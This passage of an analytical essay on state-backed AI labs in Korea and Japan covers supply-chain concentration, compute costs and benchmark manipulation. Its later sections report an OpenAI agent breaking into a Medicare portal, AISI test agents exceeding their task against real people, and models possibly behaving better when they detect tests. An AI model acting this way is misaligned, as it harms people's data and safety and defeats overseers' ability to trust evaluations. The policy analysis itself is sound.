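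Exclusive data could protect a champion for longer. Noetra hopes to train its models for robots on data from its investors' factories and other operations. *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the research firm IDC, notes that each of the 44 investors treats such data as confidential and as an advantage over competitors. If they all gave it to Noetra and to nobody else, a rival could not catch up just by buying the same chips. IDC doubts that they will hand over their most valuable data, and worries that their competing demands could produce a model that is ideal for none of them. In Korea's tournament, by contrast, the government spent about $45 million on data in the first round, and the teams shared most of what it bought. If the frontier project's data goes only to the winner, the much larger sum planned for that data will instead make it harder for rivals to compete.

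Alternative models also help oversight a little, because a minister can more easily suspend a dangerous model if hospitals and offices can switch to another one the same day.

### The concentrated parts of the AI industry

Market power is easier to find among AI labs' suppliers than among the labs themselves. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, at several stages of the supply chain.

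| Stage | HHI | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | About 1,150 | Largest has 19% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Top three have 63% |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | 4,174 | Largest has about 57% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 8,100 | TSMC has 90% |

One firm also sells about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. Akimitsu gives no HHI for this market, but that firm's share alone contributes 86², or 7,396, points.

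The model-use figure is the weakest of the four. It comes from one day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. Its customers chose it partly because it makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than a ministry or a bank would. The cloud figure uses revenue instead of computing capacity, and the memory and packaging figures rely on analysts' estimates. All four cover the world market, so they would not show a champion's monopoly on one government's orders.

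Akimitsu's calculation by country is less reassuring for Korea and Japan. The HHI for the nationality of frontier-model developers rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the latest figure covers only 23 models. Customers can choose from many labs, but most are under US or Chinese jurisdiction.

The memory market has only three suppliers, and two of them are Samsung and SK Hynix. These firms, which the Korean state helped to build, therefore have a far stronger position in the AI industry than a new Korean lab is likely to gain. Their strength depends on factories that few others can build, while a lab whose model is only as good as several free ones has no comparable advantage.

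### What the money buys, and how long it lasts

A steelworks can run for decades if its owner keeps relining the furnaces, and POSCO's plant at Pohang has made steel since 1973. A chip plant's building may last as long, but its owner has to replace the tools to make newer chips. Companies often write off GPU servers over five or six years, and labs that compete at the frontier want new ones sooner. AI models become outdated much faster. Motif released a test version of Motif 3 in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Motif 3 (Beta)* already lists it as out of date because Motif has replaced it.

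Short-lived assets make it harder for a champion to rely on past support. POSCO kept its mills after the state sold its shares, but a lab that loses its funding will have an obsolete model within a year or two. A lab will also ask for more money much sooner than a steelmaker would. Each request gives the government a chance to refuse, though a ministry with a soft budget constraint could agree every time.

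Another advantage of GPUs over a half-built mill is that a different lab can use them. In the earlier illustration of Dewatripont and Maskin's argument, a bank had lent 100 to a poor project and would lose 70 by finishing it but 100 by stopping. Suppose the loan had bought GPUs that another lab would buy for 60 now, but for only 20 after the project is finished. The bank would now lose 40 by stopping and 50 by finishing (70 less the 20 from resale), so it would stop.

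Korea's tournament uses this advantage by moving a losing team's resources to the survivors. Kan and colleagues report that in the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. If the frontier project puts the chips inside a company that the state partly owns, moving them will be much harder, because other shareholders will own part of them too. To keep its threat to withdraw the chips credible, a government could buy them itself and lend them to the lab.

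Entry is also cheaper than the argument for a single champion suggests, at least below the frontier. Motif built an early version of its model in about five months with 30 developers and some 700 state-supplied GPUs, according to *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입* (서, 2026). Kan and colleagues call the finished model the best open model from outside China and estimate its computing cost, including experiments, at about $15 million. The planned state investment in the frontier project is more than 200 times that sum. The comparison overstates Motif's cost advantage, since it leaves out salaries and data, and its model remained well behind the leaders. But a government could fund many such teams for the price of one frontier attempt.

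Both countries' champions depend on Nvidia, which limits what they can control. Of the 4.7 trillion won that Korea plans to invest, about 83 percent would pay for imported GPUs, so a 10 percent rise in their price would add about 8.3 percent to the cost. If the United States blocked the sale, Korea could not buy a substitute, because its own AI chip makers remain behind Nvidia. Japan's Noetra also depends on Nvidia, and its GPUs will no longer be new when they start running. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which should start running in June 2028, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*.

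Nvidia is unlikely to impose discipline on a government-backed lab as Delta and the Pentagon did on Korean Air, though a foreign supplier could in principle do so. Kan and colleagues argue that Nvidia needs national AI projects because most of its chips otherwise go to a few American companies, several of which are designing their own. A supplier looking for new customers has little reason to ask whether such a lab is well run.

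Skilled staff are the asset that a government can least control. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave Korea to find money and computing power, whereas a steelworks could never move abroad. A lab can also resist inspection by threatening to leave. But an engineer with several job offers risks less by reporting a danger than a steelworker in a company town would.

Noetra borrows its engineers from its main shareholders, a state research institute and the AI company Preferred Networks. If it fails, they can return to their employers, so Japan would not lose their skills. While it operates, however, Noetra has some of the few people in Japan who can build a large model from scratch, so a competitor could be short of experts even if it had plenty of money. Counting only state funding and GPUs would miss this concentration of expertise.

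### Benchmarks are easier to manipulate than exports

Export sales were an imperfect test of Korean firms, but they were expensive to fake. A shipyard that built ships for $125 million each and sold them for $100 million lost $25 million on every sale. An AI lab can raise its score on a public benchmark by training its model on similar questions. It pays for that training once, and the higher score then appears in every ranking that uses the benchmark.

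A small industry now helps labs prepare for particular benchmarks. 장 (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관*, names the American firm AfterQuery as a seller of data and training methods for this purpose. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, has responded by using more questions that labs cannot see. Private tests made up 20 percent of the index until early September 2026, then 40 percent. Since October, tests with private questions or withheld answers have made up 60 percent. George Cameron, a co-founder of the company, told 장 that combining many tests also makes it harder to win by preparing for one. He said the September change had nothing to do with Motif's elimination.

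Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder, but someone still has to choose which abilities to measure. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and a day later, after Artificial Analysis changed the tests, it ranked second in the world. LG's team had the best benchmark result in the tournament's first round and the lowest index score in the second. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that labs have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for designing meaningful tests. A government that funds labs by rank therefore lets whoever chooses the tests decide part of its industrial policy.

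User panels have different weaknesses. Motif objected to its elimination and asked for detailed scores, and the ministry defended its weighting (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry at first gave only averages and gaps, but it released the totals on 27 August. SK Telecom scored 70.6 points, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8 (이승현, 2026, *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*).

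Kan and colleagues report that the user tests were not blind, so panel members knew which company had made each model and may have favoured famous names. Motif came last with users, 5 points behind the best team. It would have overtaken LG with a little over 3.2 more points, about two-thirds of that gap. Nobody has shown that familiarity made that much difference, and users may just have found Motif's model awkward. A blind test would have removed the doubt at almost no cost.

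The results of small panels also depend heavily on chance. If 184 people, the size of the public panel, each chose between two equally good models, one model would win by at least 100 votes to 84 about 27 percent of the time.

The expert reviews were the hardest part to check. According to Kan and colleagues, ten outside experts graded criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", with no public explanation of either term. A ministry official said the ministry wanted to identify models tuned too closely to particular tests. That is a reasonable aim, but the solution is better tests rather than reviews that nobody can check.

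The best substitute for an export order is probably revenue from customers who could have bought a foreign model. The price must at least cover the cost of running the service, or a lab could win customers by using public funds to sell at a loss. Downloads of a free model would not count, nor would use of Korea's public chatbot service. An order from another public body would count only if that body had its own budget and could choose a foreign supplier.

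A new lab has few customers, so its government could not judge it by sales alone and would also need to test its models. An organisation that neither the ministry nor the lab controls could write new questions for each round and compare the models blind with a few foreign ones. It could publish the scores and questions after each round. This would cost far less than the GPUs the government would fund. But neither sales nor these tests would measure safety, just as Korea's export targets did not, so the government would have to make a separate safety test a condition for further money.

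### Harm that outsiders cannot see

Chisso's mercury poisoned people around one bay, and doctors at a local university could examine patients and test the fish. An AI model can cause harm in a country where its developer has no office, and the only evidence may be in the developer's records.

An incident in Australia shows how long it can take for people outside an AI lab to find out what its systems have done. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address where Services Australia, the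 agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next afternoon.

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach three months after it happened. OpenAI accounted for 83 days of that delay, and the Australian government for the nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

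OpenAI is not a national champion, so state ownership cannot explain its silence. The case is better evidence of who controls the information. Services Australia did not discover the breach itself, although it confirmed the weakness within five days of the email. If a state-backed lab caused a similar incident, its sponsoring ministry might be the first outsider to learn of it and could decide whether anyone else did. MITI had less control over what people knew about Minamata because they could see the victims.

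Digital records can also make investigation easier. OpenAI was able to work out what its agent had done early one morning almost two months earlier, while Japan's government took twelve years to officially name the cause of Minamata disease. A law that gave an outside body access to such records could make a lab easier to investigate than a chemical plant, though the body would still have to understand them. In December 2026 AISI reported that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

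A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn to do the same in training without anyone at the lab intending it. An honest lab could then give an honest inspector a misleading result. This makes leniency harder to detect, because a ministry that wants to believe its champion is safe can cite a real test result.

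### When the government depends on the model

If a ministry runs its daily work on an AI model, that work stops when a safety institute suspends the model. This gives the government a reason to avoid inspection besides its shares in the lab. Governments also buy steel and chips for their armies, and Korea's heavy industry drive was partly an arms programme, but an army can keep using its tanks after the steelmaker fails an inspection.

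Korea has begun to move in this direction. SK Telecom has supplied an earlier version of its model for defence uses, and mt.co.kr lists this among the team's strengths in the August evaluation. Kan and colleagues were puzzled to hear that some expert reviewers worried that Motif's foreign investors might take its technology abroad, since the tournament required teams to publish their technology anyway. Security concerns can thus affect who gets support as well as how much the public learns, and outsiders can seldom check whether the concerns are justified.

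Defenders of close ties between labs and the state can reasonably argue that security agencies have staff who know how to attack computer systems and a strong motive to find faults before an enemy does. Generals whose soldiers will rely on a model should also want harder tests than ministers who want a successful launch.

AISI's own experience gives this reply some support, because a state body reported its own failure and a security agency helped to correct it. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous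 capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

However, AISI had no champion to protect, and publishing its findings is part of its job. A military agency that found a fault in a national model would probably tell the lab and keep the report secret. It might want the model to keep some dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into foreign networks. It would also test mainly for what soldiers and spies need, so it could miss a model's bad advice to patients. Security agencies would be most useful supplying skilled testers to a civilian body that could stop a release and had to tell parliament when it did.
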